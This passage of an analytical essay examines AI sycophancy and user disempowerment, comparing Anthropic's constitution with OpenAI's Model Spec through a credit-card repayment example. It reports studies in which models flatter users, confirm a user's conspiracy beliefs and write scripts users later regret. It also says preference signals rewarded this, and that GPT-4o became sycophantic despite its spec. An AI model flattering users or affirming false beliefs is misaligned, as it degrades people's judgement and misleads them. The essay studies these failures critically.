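Across the experiments, people also rated flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were about 13% more inclined to return to it. Many described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair". A company that trained on these ratings would reward the replies that made people's judgement worse.

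The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. Cheng and colleagues left out neutral replies because people often took them as agreement. Likewise, an assistant that sends $300 to each card without comment may be trying not to influence its user, but she could reasonably think it has looked at her plan and found nothing wrong.

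A borrower can check the $87 herself, but nobody can calculate who was right in a quarrel. A flattering answer about debt should therefore be easier to expose than one about a personal conflict, although the borrower will check it only if she already suspects it.

### Conversations in which users gave up their judgement

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for a related problem in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The paper calls a person *disempowered* in a situation if her beliefs about it are false, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

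An assistant could do any of these to the woman with two cards. It could agree with her mistaken belief that both cards charge 12%, or persuade her that a promise to a sister doesn't matter much. It could also send $540 to the 24% card without knowing about the promise, making her break it unintentionally.

Someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A smaller model first screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated that potential in the rest, from none to severe.

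Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common severe problem, appearing in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 daily. In a typical case, a user suspected a conspiracy and the model kept confirming it. Moderate or severe problems of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

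The problem usually began when users asked what to do or say, and they often accepted a complete script. These requests were most often about personal relationships, but money came up often too. In about 50 cases that the researchers summarised, people had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many regretted it immediately because the words didn't feel like theirs. By contrast, most people who had acted on a false belief still held it. Asking users again a week later might therefore reveal actions they regret, but it would often miss false beliefs they still hold.

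In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a thumbs-up more often than average. This held for beliefs, value judgements and actions. Sharma and colleagues also tested a *preference model*, a system that scores answers during training. Its developer had explicitly trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher.

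These rates are rough. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's over 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The researchers could see what happened after a conversation only if the user came back and mentioned it. They also acknowledge that the high ratings may partly reflect a real wish to defer to someone else. As Sunstein argued about active choosing, a busy person can have good reasons not to want to decide.

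Sharma and colleagues don't count every lost skill as disempowerment. Someone who relies on GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars has lost a skill but can still go where she wants. Forgetting how to compare interest rates would be a similar loss.

### Anthropic's constitution

If approval is an unreliable guide, developers need another account of what it means to help a user. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published long documents that set one out.

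In January 2026, Anthropic released a new *constitution* for its Claude models, which it uses in training. Mor, Abend and colleagues describe it in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* as an 84-page document written mainly for Claude itself. It lists five things Claude should pay attention to when helping someone. Anthropic's examples of them come from writing and programming, so the right-hand column here is an inference.

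| Consideration | What it covers | For the woman with two cards |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate desires | What the user is asking for, read neither too literally nor too liberally | Someone to make this month's payments |
| Final goals | The purpose behind the request | Getting out of debt, and doing it cheaply if that is what she wrote |
| Background desiderata | Standards she would expect without mentioning them | No missed minimums, and enough left for the rent |
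| Autonomy | Her right to decide matters within her own life | Whether to treat her sister's card differently |
| Wellbeing | Her long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests | Whether the debts are growing or making her ill |

Two of Anthropic's programming examples are easy to apply to money. If a user asks Claude to fix one bug and Claude notices others, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. If the user wants the bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can voice its concerns but should respect the user's wishes and try to do it their way.

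Anthropic also considers it acceptable for people to rely on Claude in ways they "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can then supply it. Claude should act differently if she has said that she wants to improve her own skills.

This is a reflective preference, which raises the familiar problem that someone has to estimate it. But Anthropic applies the test to her reliance on Claude, not to each of her choices. A borrower could endorse relying on Claude for years to calculate her payments and still object if it decided which promises she should keep. So the test gives Claude no reason to overrule her about the even split.

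### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every rule and instruction a level of authority, which determines who may set it aside. OpenAI calls this the *chain of command*. The version of 27 October 2025 has five levels.

| Level | Who can set the rule aside | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody | Stay within the tasks and spending that the user agreed to |
| System | OpenAI | Comply with applicable laws |
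| Developer | OpenAI, or the company that built the app | Discuss only this shop's products |
| User | The user or the developer, but only explicitly | Be truthful and objective |
| Guideline | The user or the developer, even implicitly | Avoid swearing |

The two lowest levels differ in what it takes to change a default. Context, background knowledge or the user's history can override a guideline. If a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, it can swear even if she didn't mention swearing. A user-level default changes only if she explicitly asks. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness shouldn't drift because of a vague impression of what the user would like, and that an explicit instruction keeps any change visible.

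OpenAI has updated the text since October. Its *Model Release Notes* list a version dated 18 December 2025, which mainly added rules for teenagers, and another dated 18 August 2026. The August version, the latest listed that month, clarifies how assistants should handle false premises and communicate their limits. Neither update's summary mentions a change to the levels of authority.

### The debt case under both sets of rules

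Neither company gives a rule for paying off credit cards, so we have to infer how their texts apply to the woman with two cards. The answer depends on whether she has said nothing, has a habit, or has given an instruction.

If she has just opened both accounts and asks an assistant to handle the bills, OpenAI wants it to assume that she has the goals of "an average, reasonable human being". Most such people want to pay less interest, so the assistant would probably propose sending $540 to the 24% card. It would also need to agree with her on what it may do. In OpenAI's example of a business trip, the assistant lists the flights, hotel and a $4,000 limit, and asks the user to confirm before it books anything. For the cards, it could show her both amounts and the $600 monthly limit. Claude would probably make the same proposal, because paying less interest serves her most likely final goal.

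A habit is harder to handle under either text. OpenAI tells the assistant to consider the user's history when interpreting her request, so two years of even payments count in favour of another. But she also wrote that she wants to get out of debt cheaply. When an instruction seems to conflict with what the user wants, OpenAI tells the assistant to lean towards asking before it does anything costly. So the assistant should probably show her both totals and ask which she prefers.

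Her habit also shouldn't stop the assistant from mentioning the cost. If being truthful includes giving a straight answer about the $87, only an explicit request can change that, and making twenty-four equal payments isn't one. She could still say "I know, stop telling me", as a client could to a human agent.

The example of the extra bugs suggests something similar for Claude. Claude would be reading her request to "handle my payments" too literally if it copied the even split without comment, and too liberally if it moved $240 to the other card without asking. It can point out the cost and leave the decision to her.

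The texts are clearest about the user who has insisted on an even split. OpenAI compares the assistant to a conscientious employee, who may politely push back but should respect the user's final decision. Under its root-level rule on scope, the assistant must keep to what it and the user agreed, with no exception for a step outside the agreement that looks better for her. If she has agreed to two payments of $300, the assistant can't send $540 and $60 instead. Anthropic reaches the same result through its example of the disputed bug fix, but offers this as guidance for Claude's judgement and not as an absolute prohibition.

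Both companies therefore come close to the human agent's duty to object and then obey, though without the support of a court. In the formal model of obedience, a robot should disobey whenever it expects that disobeying will benefit the user. OpenAI's scope rule is stricter, because it doesn't let the assistant disobey however large the expected benefit.

### Harder cases

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a later message replaces an earlier one with the same authority. If a user asks the model in January to refuse to let her cancel a plan in March, and then asks in March to cancel, the model would follow the later request. An app's developer could probably prevent this, because developers' instructions outrank users'. For example, the developer could require a two-day wait before any cancellation, and the model would have to enforce it. A user who wants a binding commitment would therefore have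 to find an app that offers one.

The same ranking gives developers power they could misuse. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop tells its assistant not to bring up competitors' products, and the assistant complies. A card issuer could give similar instructions to an assistant that helps customers with their debts. OpenAI defends giving developers wide latitude by arguing that those who restrict users too much will lose them to competitors. But users will leave only if they notice a problem, and many people with two cards may never have calculated what their split costs them.

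OpenAI forbids its model to pursue revenue for OpenAI. If a user says that money is tight and asks whether to pay for ChatGPT, the model should compare the plans and tell her that the free one may be enough. The rule also covers other providers of language models, but not card issuers.

The two models might respond differently to the client who wants to put $30,000 into one drug company. OpenAI tells its assistant never to refuse a request unless the chain of command requires it to. Buying the shares is legal, so an assistant with the power to trade would have to warn her and then place the order if she still wanted it. When something legal endangers only the user, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally to favour her autonomy. Claude would probably place the order too, but the client can be less certain of this because Anthropic also lets Claude openly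 decline a task.

### How much the texts leave open

Neither company sets out a formula for deciding when a loss is large enough to justify a question. Anthropic gives Claude five considerations without assigning them weights. A slight difference in how a model weighs the woman's wellbeing against her immediate request could therefore determine whether it interrupts her over $87, and either choice would arguably follow the constitution.

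OpenAI's levels settle conflicts between a higher rule and a lower one, but not between two rules at the same level. The blogger thezvi raised this problem about the February 2025 version in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. In the card case, for example, the assistant should ask before doing something potentially costly, but it should also avoid unnecessary questions. Both principles are root-level, so the assistant must judge whether a question about $87 is unnecessary.

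When two root-level principles conflict, OpenAI tells the model to do nothing. Doing nothing is sensible for an agent about to delete files, but it could be expensive for one that pays bills. If the assistant can't decide how to divide the $600 and the due date passes, the woman owes late fees on both cards. She would be better off with an agreed fallback, such as sending the minimum to each card.

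The texts also contain assumptions about what people want. OpenAI tells its models to assume that users have a weak preference for self-actualisation, kindness, truth and human flourishing, unless evidence suggests otherwise. OpenAI chose this list, though few people would object to it. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a machine can't infer anyone's wishes from behaviour without some assumptions of this kind. Because OpenAI publishes its assumptions, people can at least dispute them.

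Anthropic leaves so much to judgement because it concluded, according to the technology news site The Decoder, that a model needs to understand why a behaviour matters to act well in new situations. Anthropic's example is a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when someone discusses an emotional topic. Claude might learn from such a rule that it is the kind of entity that cares more about ticking boxes than about helping. A rule that Claude must always recommend paying the highest-rate debt first could have a similar effect. The advice would be right for most borrowers, but Claude would keep repeating it to a woman who had already explained her promise.

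OpenAI puts more trust in written rules. It argues that greater intelligence won't enable a model to work out which trade-offs to make, because people disagree about values and no calculation can resolve those disagreements. If a model's only rule were to be helpful and safe, the public would have nothing specific to criticise, and the model would make all the decisions. OpenAI also doesn't want its models to follow only the instructions the company considers good for society, because it would then be judging morality for everyone.

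Still, OpenAI accepts that written rules can't cover everything. For side effects, it gives the model a list of factors to balance, including how easily an action can be reversed and how much it might surprise the user. It compares this to a legal system, in which a constitution needs rulings on particular cases. But courts publish their rulings, so people can predict how their own cases will be decided. When a model decides that $87 is enough to ask the user about, nobody records the decision as a precedent, and the model may decide differently for the next user.

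App developers could supply some of that predictability. OpenAI suggests recording the agreed scope in a fixed format, with fields for the maximum cost and the latest time, and requires every scope to expire. A payment app could add a field for the smallest saving worth asking the user about, and let each user set it. OpenAI warns against asking too often, because people who confirm many trivial actions may start to confirm everything automatically.

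### Whether the models comply

The GPT-4o update is the clearest evidence that publishing a rule doesn't ensure a model will follow it. OpenAI says its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when it released the update. But the reward signals made the model sycophantic anyway, and the company wasn't checking for that.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow its Model Spec. It usually writes the spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, so training can lag behind. Training can also accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it can't cover every situation users create. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave wrongly when circumstances change.

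*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests that OpenAI released to measure how well models follow its Model Spec. The tests cover as many of the document's statements as possible, with a few examples each. OpenAI reports broad improvement from older models to newer ones, though a small part of it comes from judging old models by rules written after their release. Because each rule has so few examples, a model could pass the tests and still handle household money badly.

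Independent experiments suggest some specific weaknesses. OpenAI tells its models to state their assumptions when they aren't sure what a user wants, but Hosseini and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 was among the models that guessed without saying so. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, GPT-5.4's predictions matched people's past choices about as often as their written instructions. Ellis and Huang had asked it to predict what a person would choose, not to obey her, so this didn't breach the Model Spec. But a payment app that used such predictions to fill in amounts would often give a user's past choices more weight than her written instructions.

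There is less evidence about Anthropic's constitution. The conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied took place a month before Anthropic published it, so they can't show whether it works, but they do provide a baseline. Anthropic could repeat the study with models trained on the new text to see whether Claude gives people finished scripts less often when a decision depends on their own values. It would have to look at more than the ratings, because users might like the new models less.
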